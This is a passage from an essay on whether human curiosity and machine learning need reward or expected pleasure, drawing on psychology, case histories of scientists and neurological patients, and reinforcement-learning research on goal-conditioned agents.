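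Murayama also argues that people underestimate how rewarding it will be to learn or to work at something. In several experiments, people predicted how engaged they would be by a dull half-hour task and then did it. They were more engaged than they had predicted, though the gap shrank or disappeared when they were paid. This is a problem for the view that people inquire because of the pleasure they expect. If people routinely expect too little, some of them will begin and continue investigations they did not think they would enjoy. Information could still reinforce their inquiry, since that kind of reinforcement doesn't depend on expected pleasure.

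### When anything can count as a reward

Suppose a historian spends ten years in an archive and says that she neither enjoyed it nor expected to. Someone who thinks inquiry requires reward might say that the answers must have been rewarding, or she would have stopped. But if her persistence is the only evidence of the reward, nothing a historian did could count against the theory.

In *Grasping the Impalpable*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) invites this objection by defining reward as the internal factor that selects for repetition the mental process it follows. Even painful experiences must then contain some reward, because they hold people's attention. He suggests that they combine brief bursts of reward for paying attention with longer stretches that make things worse overall. The historian was rewarded on this definition. But people can also get this kind of reward from dread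 or an intrusive memory, so it is not the same as pleasure, and the definition cannot support the claim that sustained inquiry needs expected pleasure.

Ainslie does answer a charge of circularity, though a different one. He thinks people can produce reward in their own minds without food or any other outside trigger, which he calls endogenous reward. It seems that people could then reward themselves all day for doing nothing. He answers that endogenous reward depends on an appetite, such as suspense, which impatience spoils. A solitaire player could win every game by cheating, but she soon learns that such wins feel worthless. To keep her appetite, she has to tie the reward to events that are rare, surprising and outside her control.

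A hard question is a good source of such events, because the answer doesn't depend on what the investigator wants it to be. Ainslie observes that the most satisfying puzzles lead to new ones, which agrees with Murayama. He also cites a finding that people enjoy a gift more when it is unexplained than when it is explained at once. In another experiment he describes, students could hand in paperwork nearby or take a 15-minute walk to hand it in elsewhere, and they got a chocolate either way. Most walked only if the distant site offered a different kind of chocolate. It didn't matter which kind, and students valued the two equally. Those who walked reported being happier than those who stayed. The different chocolate gave them a pretext for walking, and having that goal seems to have made the walk worth taking, much as Butler would have predicted.

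None of this rescues the bare definition. It does add limits on when reward can occur, and a theory with limits can be wrong.

### Predictions that could fail

Paul Meehl answered a similar charge against the law of effect in 1950. He argued that you can identify a reward by seeing that it strengthens one action, as long as you then predict that it will strengthen others. If it doesn't strengthen them, you were wrong to call it a reward.

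According to Murayama and Jach (2025), in *Response to the critiques (and encouragements) on our critique of motivation constructs*, Ainslie similarly argues that when people are curious, gaining information counts as a reward only if it behaves like the rewards researchers have studied elsewhere, varies in its effect over time, and depends on some kind of appetite. Murayama and Jach reply that researchers have studied the changes over time, but that "we still know little" about the other two conditions. They also concede that Murayama's theory doesn't yet explain how people notice a gap in their knowledge.

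The matching law provides one test. When animals divide their time between two sources of food, the share of responses B that each source gets roughly equals its share of the rewards R:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

If answers reward a curious person, and one key produces 30 answers an hour while another produces 10, the matching law predicts that the person should press the first about 75% of the time. Pressing it half the time would count against the theory, however curious the person seemed. In 2021 Heyman and Moncaleano reported that people's attention followed the matching law when it gave them only the chance to add small numbers, with no feedback on whether their sums were right. This is the kind of result that would support the theory, although adding small numbers is much simpler than carrying out an investigation.

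Appetite is harder to test because food loses its value as an animal eats, while Murayama expects knowledge to make people want more of it. If defenders accept either result after the fact, the claim is empty again. The formula for gaps could prevent this by committing them to a prediction in advance. An experimenter could give one group ten facts that cover a small subject completely, and another group ten facts from a subject with hundreds. Interest should rise and then fall in the first group, and keep rising in the second. The experimenter should decide when each person stops, to avoid the problem with the students who read about Burkina Faso.

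Murayama also predicts that if money and answers use the same reward system, and money is more noticeable, then paying people for a task and later stopping should weaken the reward they get from the task itself. In one experiment he cites, the striatum was active while people played a game without pay, but no longer active in people who had been paid to play and then stopped being paid. This result fits the prediction, though disappointment at losing the money might have the same effect.

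In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie notes that 26 commentators from several disciplines shared his assumption that people compare all their options in a single currency of reward. The assumption still needs testing, but the trades of answers for tokens, juice and the risk of shocks support it, because people and monkeys seem able to weigh information against other things. However, a person can weigh two goals against each other without expecting to enjoy either, so a single currency need not be pleasure.

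The most informative way to test the claim about pleasure is to remove the pleasure. If people investigate because they expect to enjoy the answers, then people who know they no longer enjoy anything should stop investigating or never start. Some scientists have described working in that condition.

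## People who think and investigate without pleasure

Charles Darwin seems at first to be a scientist of this kind, because he kept working after he lost his pleasure in poetry. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, written in his sixties, he recalled that poetry had given him great pleasure until he was thirty or older. Now he could not endure a line of it, Shakespeare was so dull that it nauseated him, and music mostly set him thinking about his work. He wrote that his mind seemed to have become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws" out of facts. He went on producing books about climbing plants, insect-eating plants and earthworms.

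Darwin still took pleasure in science after he had lost his pleasure in the arts. He wrote that no other small discovery had pleased him as much as working out why primroses and some other plants have two forms of flower. He had first thought that the plants were turning into separate male and female kinds, until his own seed counts proved him wrong. He also still loved novels.

In his memoir, Darwin attributed his patience with unsolved problems to a "steady and ardent" love of science, an ambition to impress other naturalists, and a strong desire since his youth to explain whatever he observed. This account fits both the psychological hedonist's view that he expected to enjoy the explanations and Butler's view that people enjoy getting things because they want them.

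### Mill's winter and Cavendish's face

The philosopher John Stuart Mill comes closer to having lost all pleasure. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls asking himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and answering no. He concluded that if the reforms had lost their charm, working for them could never interest him again. One would expect this if people work only for the pleasure they foresee. Yet he kept up his usual occupations through the winter, "mechanically, by the mere force of habit". He wrote and delivered several speeches to a debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing about them.

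Mill attributed his ability to keep making speeches without pleasure to years of drilling in mental exercise. The mice that came to repeat a choice because they had made it before are a much simpler example of behavior sustained by repetition. Mill's speeches are good evidence that difficult thinking can continue without expected pleasure, at least for a few months. They are weaker evidence about inquiry, because a trained debater can make a speech without wanting to find anything out.

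Mill did investigate what had gone wrong with him that winter. His teachers had taught him that people come to desire things by associating them with pleasure. He concluded that constant analysis had dissolved these associations in him, because analysis separates ideas that only chance has joined. He can't have expected much relief from this thinking, as a hedonist might suggest, because he wrote that the longer he dwelt on his condition, the more hopeless it seemed. The difficulty with this example is that depressed people often brood whether they want to or not, which is not quite the same as keeping up an investigation.

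Along with pleasure, Mill lost any real desire for the ends he had trained to pursue, and he described himself as a ship with "a rudder, but no sail". His case therefore doesn't show what a person would do if they still wanted an answer but expected no pleasure from it. Mill doubted that he could bear to live that way for more than a year, but after about half a year a passage in a French memoir moved him to tears and he began to recover.

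Henry Cavendish, the chemist and physicist who identified hydrogen, had a reputation for feeling nothing. George Wilson's 1851 biography describes him as a man who did not love, hate, hope or fear. According to Wilson, Cavendish believed that the universe consisted only of things to weigh, number and measure, and that his calling was to get through as many of them as he could in his lifetime. If this portrait is accurate, Cavendish investigated nature for decades without any feeling driving him.

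Laudator Temporis Acti's *One of the Most Ungregarious of Beings* (2011) reproduces pages in which Wilson quotes witnesses who describe Cavendish differently. One had seen him stand for a long time on the landing outside a scientific gathering, without the courage to open the door. Humphry Davy said he was afraid of strangers. W. H. Pepys was describing some experiments with a battery when he noticed an old man in a faded violet suit listening closely. It was Cavendish, who hurried away when Pepys caught his eye but was soon listening again. At a later dinner, he asked Pepys about what he had heard.

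So Cavendish did feel fear, and he was interested enough in other people's experiments to put up with it. People watching him from across a room could not have known whether he enjoyed them. Wilson, who was born after Cavendish died, probably mistook his extreme shyness for a lack of feeling.

A memoir is better evidence than a biography because the writer had the experience. It can show that someone kept thinking while believing there was nothing to enjoy. It can't rule out small pleasures that the writer overlooked or forgot, and Mill's account was published almost fifty years after the events it describes. Memoirs are also a biased sample, because scientists who lost all pleasure and gave up seldom write about it.

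Similar doubts apply to scientists' claims that pleasure is their motive. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Method* (1908) that a scientist studies nature because he takes pleasure in it, and takes pleasure in it because it is beautiful. Poincaré was presumably right about himself, but he was generalising about everyone else. His remark also leaves open whether scientists work to get a pleasure they expect or carry on because they enjoy the work at the time.

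### How unpleasant it is to think

Mill and Cavendish were unusual people, and Mill was ill. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at more ordinary thinkers, combining 170 studies that covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people. Pilots flew simulated missions, trainee surgeons operated, and students sorted sounds. After each task, people rated from 0 to 100 how hard they had to work. On the same scale, they gave a single rating for how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt.

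Each extra point of effort went with 0.85 extra points of these bad feelings (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). If one task averaged 40 for effort and another 60, the second would be expected to score 17 points higher for frustration. David and colleagues tested fifteen factors that might weaken the link, such as education, experience, feedback and whether people could make their own decisions. The only one that mattered was whether the study came from Asia, where the link was weaker but still clear.

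Frustration averaged only 34.6, so the typical task was not miserable. The questionnaire also had no item for pleasure, and people can enjoy a puzzle that frustrates them. No one varied the effort experimentally. The analysis compares average ratings across different groups, so it doesn't show that a particular person feels worse when thinking harder.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort question measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely someone thinks. *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025) supports this objection. In two studies, 902 people read demanding passages and reported both how much effort the text had required and how much they had put in regardless of that. Required effort was associated with unpleasant feelings and mental fatigue, while the effort people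 chose to invest was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation.

Grund and colleagues also doubt that the 358 tasks included any thinking that people had started for themselves. David and colleagues had answered a similar objection by arguing that if people's own motivation made effort pleasant, the link should have been weaker in tasks that gave them more control, and it wasn't. But one of the tasks they counted as high in control was a driving simulation in which people could choose their route, which is very different from choosing to study primroses for years, as Darwin did.

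Suppose that mental effort is always unpleasant anyway. Someone would then have to explain why millions of people play chess. David and colleagues suggest that people enjoy it "despite the effort, not because of it". On this view,

net value = expected benefits − cost of effort

If the benefits of a game are worth 50 to a player and the effort subtracts 30, the net value is 20 and the player chooses to play. This explains why people play chess, but the benefits don't have to be pleasures. For the woman with the flooded cellar, the benefit could be a dry cellar.

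### When effort becomes valuable

People avoid effort, yet they sometimes seem to value it. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues called this the "effort paradox" in 2018. One proposed explanation is that effort acquires value from the rewards that follow it. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which five rats got a reward for running back and forth along an alley five times, and five others got one for doing so once. The first group later put more effort into an unrelated task, pressing a lever.

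This is Hull's secondary reinforcement again, with effort in place of money. People might acquire a taste for hard problems in the same way, and later work on one without expecting any pleasure from it.

Rewarding people for effort may make them more willing to think hard without making it more pleasant. The research on rewarded effort, much of it with hungry animals, measured behavior rather than feelings. In the meta-analysis, people with more education or work experience, who had presumably been rewarded more often for thinking, found effort no less frustrating than others did. Extra dopamine had a similar effect in mice, which pursued sugar more keenly without liking it more.

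Effort can also make people value the result more. Bijleveld told Radboud University that working hard on something makes it more meaningful. Psychologists have long suspected that people who put up with something unpleasant to reach a goal later infer that the goal must have been worth it. Someone two years into a difficult proof may care about it more than she did at the start, partly because of the work she has put in. This could help explain why people persist with such work, but not why they start it.

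People may not have a general like or dislike of mental effort. *No Evidence for a Generalized Construct of Cognitive Effort Avoidance* reports that people avoided effort on average in each of several tests, but those who avoided it most in one test did not consistently do so in the others. In all but one test, avoidance correlated mainly with how well people performed on that task. A laboratory measure of how much someone dislikes mental arithmetic is therefore a poor predictor of how long they would work on a question of their own.

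### Losing pleasure and losing interest

Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, is common in depression and schizophrenia. If inquiry depends on expected pleasure, people with anhedonia should do less of it. David and colleagues report that people with either illness tend to avoid activities that take a lot of effort. In most of this research, patients choose between options that differ in effort and reward, and researchers record only the choice, seldom asking how the effort feels. A patient might turn down the harder option because the reward has lost its appeal, because effort feels worse than it used to, or because success seems unlikely.

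Psychiatrists count a marked loss of "interest or pleasure" as a single symptom of depression, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show whether a patient who has stopped reading has lost the wanting, the liking or, as apparently happened to Mill, both.

Anhedonia could affect learning in two ways, which a small change to the learning rule from the experiments with fractals can separate:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

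Here ρ is how much a reward matters to the learner. Suppose one key gives a point 80% of the time and another 40%. The values settle at around 0.8 and 0.4 for a learner with ρ = 1, and at around 0.4 and 0.2 for a learner with ρ = 0.5. The second learner still knows which key is better but has half as much incentive to choose it. A learner with a low α would eventually reach the same values as others with the same ρ, only more slowly.

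In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013), Quentin Huys, Diego Pizzagalli and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to several hundred sessions of a simple reward task. Anhedonia was associated mainly with lower sensitivity to reward, and less with the speed of learning. This is consistent with the finding that rats learned normally about tastes after losing their dopamine. But the task offered small rewards for easy judgements, so we can't infer from it whether someone with anhedonia who badly wants to know something will keep looking for the answer.

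### Minds that are empty until someone asks

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described a 25-year-old businessman who had suffered brain damage after a wasp sting. He lay awake on his bed for hours, asking nothing and taking no interest in anyone. When someone prompted him, he could play high-level bridge. Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, call his condition auto-activation deficit. It follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. Patients typically don't feel bored, frustrated or depressed. When asked what they are thinking about, they may say their mind is blank.

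Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm". Over the next seven years he occasionally taught, as a matter of routine, and attended board meetings, where he never chose to speak. He sat silently in front of his neurologist until asked something, then replied briefly and sensibly. He always explained his silence by saying that he had had "no idea, no question, no thought at all".

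The professor's memory was intact and he still performed at a high intellectual level, so he had not lost the ability to think. But he did badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or by shape, and are told only whether each attempt is right or wrong. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. Perhaps he couldn't learn from the feedback, or perhaps he never came up with rules to try. Either would be a serious handicap for a scientist, even one who could answer any question put to him.

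Habib thinks the root of the condition is emotional. He cites a retired police officer with similar damage who never asked for food, even after more than a day without it. The officer ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as those he used to like. If these patients have lost their pleasures, a hedonist can cite them as evidence for hedonism.

*Disconnecting force from money* points to a different explanation. Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen with untreated Parkinson's disease squeezed a hand grip. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they won more money by squeezing harder, and the sum at stake varied. The two groups followed instructions equally well, and the money produced similar changes in their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease adjusted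 their grip to the amount of money. The patients with auto-activation deficit seemed to register the money without acting on it.

Skin conductance can't distinguish pleasure from other kinds of arousal, and the researchers compared the patients with people who had another disease of the basal ganglia, not with healthy people. Still, Schmidt and colleagues write that such patients may react appropriately to good or bad news before returning to their neutral state. Such reactions are hard to explain if the patients' only problem is that nothing feels good or bad.

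*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a theory of what goes wrong, proposed by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, two of the researchers on that experiment. In their theory, the basal ganglia normally amplify a signal that helps the prefrontal cortex select thoughts and actions. Without the amplified signal, patients can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the prospect of a reward no longer prompts them to act to get it. On this theory, people need a motivational system to start thinking on their own, and expecting pleasure isn't enough if that system has failed.

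Having a goal may not be enough either. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related condition, adynamia, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. A defender of Butler has to accept that someone can want an answer, in the sense of sincerely planning to find it, and still not look for it.

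The fault might lie in a starting mechanism that has little to do with motivation. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare the failure to begin a thought with how some people with Parkinson's disease suddenly freeze while walking. But Habib quotes another French team, who found that their patients' actions also tended to stop without continued prompting, which a problem with starting alone would not explain. One of these patients, a 19-year-old woman, sat down for a short rest on a bench in her Corsican village one morning and was still there after sunset.

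## Artificial agents given goals instead of rewards

Nobody can be sure that a brain contains no reward signal. The patients who could describe their plans but never began them might have lost such a signal, the mechanism that starts actions, or both. A programmer can inspect every number inside an artificial agent, so it should be easier to leave the reward out and see whether the agent still learns what to do. Several research groups say they have done this. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a goal is mathematically equivalent to a reward.

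### Goals as a single number

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. The goal of winning at chess, for example, becomes a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the hypothesis is true, giving an agent a goal is always equivalent to giving it some reward.

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, offers the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. One simple reward in a complicated world could therefore produce perception, memory and social intelligence together. The paper's best example is AlphaZero, a program that got no reward in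 a game of Go until the last move, but still discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that this thesis is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders mostly point out that known abilities are consistent with it. That seems fair for the squirrel, which would behave the same way if it had learned about nuts from state prediction errors. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) rejects the idea that a single number could suffice as the reward.

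Even if reward is enough for intelligence, it may not be necessary. But Silver and colleagues also write that, over long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", by which they mean feedback from rewards. If this claim covers all learning, Blodgett's rats already count against it. Artificial agents can test the narrower claim that learning what to do requires such feedback.

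### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a full record of what an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, would rank everything in the same order. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

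1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy at all fails this condition.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for any prize fails this condition.
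5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them or leave it alone, but cannot reverse it.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They already guarantee a reward of a kind, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes the need for that memory. It lets the worth u of a whole history break up into the reward for its first step t and the discounted worth of the rest, h:

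u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If two futures are worth 10 and 6, and the step before them brings a reward of 1 with a discount of 0.5, the futures are worth 6 and 4 when that step is included. The difference shrinks from 4 to 2, but the first future is still worth more.

Some sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose a delivery firm wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average accident risk at or below 1%. A fast route gives 10 deliveries with a 2% risk, and a slow route gives 6 with no risk, so the firm prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the driver takes the route or stays in the depot. The fast route then gives 5 deliveries on average with a 1% risk, and the slow one gives 3 with no risk. The firm now prefers the fast route, which violates independence, so no single reward number can express its goal. Bowling and colleagues give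 a more abstract example with the same structure.

### Pressing the same button twice

A small example shows how the fifth condition can fail. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with two states and two actions whose task is to take a different action in each state. The task is easier to picture if the names of the actions are swapped in one state, so that the agent must take the same action in both.

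A robot presses the left or right button in room A, moves to room B, presses left or right there, and stops. We want it to press the same button in both rooms, and we don't care which. There are four policies, and a Markov reward gives a number to each button in each room:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left in A, left in B | A-left + B-left |
| Right in A, right in B | A-right + B-right |
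| Left in A, right in B | A-left + B-right |
| Right in A, left in B | A-right + B-left |

Together, the two matching policies use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two mismatched ones, so both pairs have the same sum. Suppose the matching policies both earn the highest possible total, m. The mismatched policies must then also add up to 2m. Neither can earn more than m, so both earn exactly m. Any reward that makes both matching policies optimal therefore makes the mismatched ones optimal too.

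Abel and colleagues proved that no reward matches the task in this example, however the rooms connect and however much later rewards count. On a grid, the task "keep moving in one direction, whichever you like" has no matching reward for a similar reason. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

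The reward in room B cannot depend on what the robot did in room A, but the better button in B does. Left is the better button in B after a left press in A and the worse one after a right press. The fifth condition forbids an earlier step from reversing a preference in this way.

A programmer can get around this in at least two ways. One is to give the robot a memory, so that "room B after pressing left" and "room B after pressing right" count as different states, and reward a match. Another is to use more than one reward number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers together can always pick out a set of deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. For the robot, one score could add 1 for pressing left in room A and subtract 1 for pressing left in room B, while a second score does the reverse. Both scores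 are 0 for the matching policies, and one is negative for each mismatched policy, so the programmer can select the matching policies by rejecting any with a negative score.

The reward hypothesis is false for some goals, though many of these exceptions disappear if the agent has more memory. But a reward of 1 on arrival does express the goal "get to this place", and most agents that researchers describe as learning without reward have a goal of this kind.

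### Goals as an input

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns one policy for one reward. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes both the current situation and a goal as inputs, so the same agent can go to room 4 today and room 9 tomorrow.

This lets the agent learn from failure. Suppose it sets out for room 9 and ends up in room 4. A learner rewarded only in room 9 would receive nothing, but a goal-conditioned learner can relabel the attempt and treat its moves as a good way to reach room 4. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method, hindsight experience replay, in 2017. Their version still uses a reward, but gives it for reaching the relabelled goal.

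A simpler method drops the reward and has the agent copy itself. The agent stores each situation, the action it took and the place it later reached, then learns to repeat that action in that situation when that place is the goal. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Both had some success at moving objects with a simulated arm, but neither had any success at steering a simulated humanoid or crossing a large maze. An agent can therefore learn some of what to do without a reward signal, but self-copying seems to work only when the agent's early attempts already contain something worth copying.

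In all these cases a person chooses the goals, but the agent in *CURIOUS* (2018) chooses its own. It tracks its success rate at several kinds of goal and practises the kind whose rate is changing fastest, in either direction. For example, if its success at pushing a cube has risen from 30% to 50%, its success at reaching a point has fallen from 90% to 70%, and it has never managed to move a cube that is out of reach, it will divide its time between pushing and reaching, because both have changed by 20 points, and largely ignore the impossible goal. Because falls count as well as rises, the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

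This is the learning progress that Oudeyer and colleagues used as an intrinsic reward, but here it selects a goal instead of an action. The agent acquires new goals without an earlier goal of the same kind, but only because someone wrote down the kinds of goal available and the rule for choosing among them, which is where de Font-Reaulx's regress ends in a machine.

### One distant goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm a single observation of a finished task, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The arm received no rewards, demonstrations or easier practice goals. It learned by a method called contrastive reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

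1. The agent makes an attempt at the goal, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program picks a stored moment and a situation that really did come later in the same attempt. It mixes this in with situations that followed other moments.
3. A network called the critic scores each situation, and the program adjusts the critic so that the real future scores higher than the others.
4. Another network, the actor, learns to choose actions for which the critic gives the goal a high score.

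The critic turns the present situation and action into one list of numbers, φ(s, a), and a possible future x into another, ψ(x). The score is their dot product, φ(s, a)·ψ(x). If the real future scores 2 and two others score 0, the critic in effect gives the real one a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79, and training pushes this towards 1. Like the state prediction error, the critic's training doesn't depend on whether the future was a good one.

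To check how hard the tasks were, Liu and colleagues first tested a program that moved at random. It did not succeed once in 600,000 attempts at any of the three robot tasks, or in 400,000 attempts at a spiral maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at putting a block in a bin, 15,895 at inserting a peg into a hole and 11,724 at solving the maze.

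Long before these successes, the arm had learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over by punching it. In one training run it learned to flick the block into the bin, and in another to lift it and drop it gently. Picking up skills without the reward that later makes them useful is called latent learning, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists it among the abilities that lifelong learning systems should have.

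A standard reward-based learner rarely reached the goal in any of the tasks, even with a detailed reward at every step. Practising on a range of easier goals that people had chosen also worked less well than always trying for the hard one. But the method did poorly when the researchers replaced the two lists of numbers with a single network that scored everything at once. When they gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze, the agent headed towards the goal and got stuck.

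Wang and colleagues used the same method with much deeper networks, with up to 1,024 layers instead of the two to five usual in reinforcement learning. They counted how many steps out of 1,000 an agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised the count from about 13 to 649 for a simulated humanoid, and from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself at the target, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it could vault over a wall.

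Reward-based methods gained nothing from going beyond four layers. One plausible reason is that a rare reward provides very little information for training a large network, whereas every step of every attempt gives the critic something to predict. But extra depth did not help much when the agents learned from fixed recordings, and often made them worse. A deep network also did no better than a shallow one when both learned only from a shallow network's attempts. Much of the gain from depth therefore depended on the agent collecting better experience.

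### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain why an agent that had never reached its goal explored so effectively. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the critic gives the agent something very like a reward.

At first the critic barely distinguishes between situations, so it rates nearly all of them as similar to the goal. The agent heads for whichever situation the critic rates most similar. If the agent passes through a place without reaching the goal, further training lowers that place's rating, and the agent tries elsewhere. Once it succeeds, the ratings of places along its route rise, and it repeats the route. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under an assumption about how training shapes the critic, that the actor maximises a discounted sum of ψ(s)·ψ(g), the similarity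 between each situation s and the goal g. They call this an implicit reward, which nobody had programmed.

They then tampered with the similarity. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same representation in the critic as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and frequently detoured through the patch even when it reached the real goal. When they gave another room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent found routes that avoided that room. This is good evidence that the similarity steers the agent's behavior and doesn't just describe it.

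### Empowerment and active inference

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that has to keep itself alive without a reward signal. It has a simple physiology, such as a level of hunger, and if it fails to carry out the right plans, it falls into a state it can never leave. For each plan, the agent computes where and when the plan would end instead of how much reward it would collect. It then chooses goals by how much they would increase its empowerment, roughly the number of different futures it can bring about. If it can reach four rooms reliably, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A key that opens four more raises this to 3 bits, and starving to death reduces it to 0. The agent therefore has a reason to eat even though it isn't penalized for being hungry. Ringstrom goes on to argue in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain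 Maximization* that empowerment could supply a lifelong agent with goals. The agent still ranks its plans by a number, but it calculates that number from its model before acting instead of receiving it afterwards as feedback. The work is a proof of principle, so how well it would scale is unknown.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference replaces reward with expectation. An agent has a model that predicts what it will sense, including that it will be warm and fed. When the predictions fail, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to make the predictions come true. Both reduce free energy, the theory's measure of the mismatch. In 2009 Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel used the theory to solve a standard problem in which a weak car has to back up one hill to get enough speed to climb another. Their agent received no reward and had instead come to expect the right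 movements. In later versions, the logarithm of an expected probability functions much like a reward. If an agent expects to find food with probability 0.9 and not to find it with probability 0.1, the logarithms are about −0.11 and −2.30, and one could call these its rewards. Agents in the theory also favor actions that reduce uncertainty, which is harder to express as a reward because it depends on what the agent believes and not only on what happens to it.

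### When "without reward" is only notation

The same kind of translation works for contrastive agents. Liu and colleagues define their agent's objective as maximizing the probability of being at the goal, and note that when states are distinct, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the left door leads to the goal in two steps and the right door in five, the attempt ends at the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

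| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, with 1 at the goal | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Discounted probability of being at the goal | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Logarithm of either | −0.21 | −0.53 |

A fully trained critic outputs the logarithm minus an amount that is the same for both doors, so it ranks the doors as a reward-based learner would. Wang and colleagues also describe their agents as learning without rewards, but their definition of the problem includes a reward function. As a description of what the agent is trying to achieve, "without reward" therefore reflects only a difference in notation.

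Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward changes how it learns. Before the first success, a temporal-difference learner with a reward of 1 at the goal receives r = 0 at every step. If all its values start at 0, its prediction error is δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and after 600,000 failures it has learned nothing. The contrastive agent has the same objective and the same correct values, but it learns from every step of every failure. If the goal changes, the contrastive critic can score the new one immediately, while the temporal-difference learner has to start its values again.

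The lack of a reward doesn't fully explain the contrastive agent's success. A learner that used hindsight also learned from its failures, but it rarely reached the goal in Liu's tasks.

The agent never receives Bastankhah's implicit reward, a measure of similarity to the goal, as a score for what it has just done. The critic learns by telling real futures from others, and the agent acts by comparing possible futures with the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues also built a simpler version without neural networks, in which the agent chooses each action by how similar the next state is to the goal, and no separate part has to learn what to do. This is close to Tolman's view that rats learn a map without reward and use it when they have a goal. The full version is less clear because the critic's scores train the actor, although those scores are forecasts of reaching the goal rather than evaluations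 of what has happened.

If any number that ranks an agent's options counts as a reward, the claim that learning what to do needs a reward signal is true by definition. Under the narrower meaning of reward, these agents are better evidence against that claim than the mice that repeated their own actions, because those mice needed water first.

Goals come before rewards in these machines. The program cannot compute how similar a room is to the goal until it has a goal, and if the goal changes, so does the implicit reward. Bowling and colleagues likewise start with preferences and derive a reward from them. Butler thought satisfaction depended on wanting in the same way. But none of this shows that a learner could acquire goals without an earlier reward or rule. Liu's robot arm, for example, got its goal of putting the block in the left-hand bin from three researchers.

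## Language models trained first by prediction and then by reward

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text, without a reward or a goal like the robot arm's. Developers later reward it for good answers. They can save a copy between the two stages, and anyone with that copy can test what the model could do before its first reward.

### Predicting the next word

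In the first stage, called pretraining, the program works through an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the program gives every token it knows a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the program to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −log p(the token that came next)

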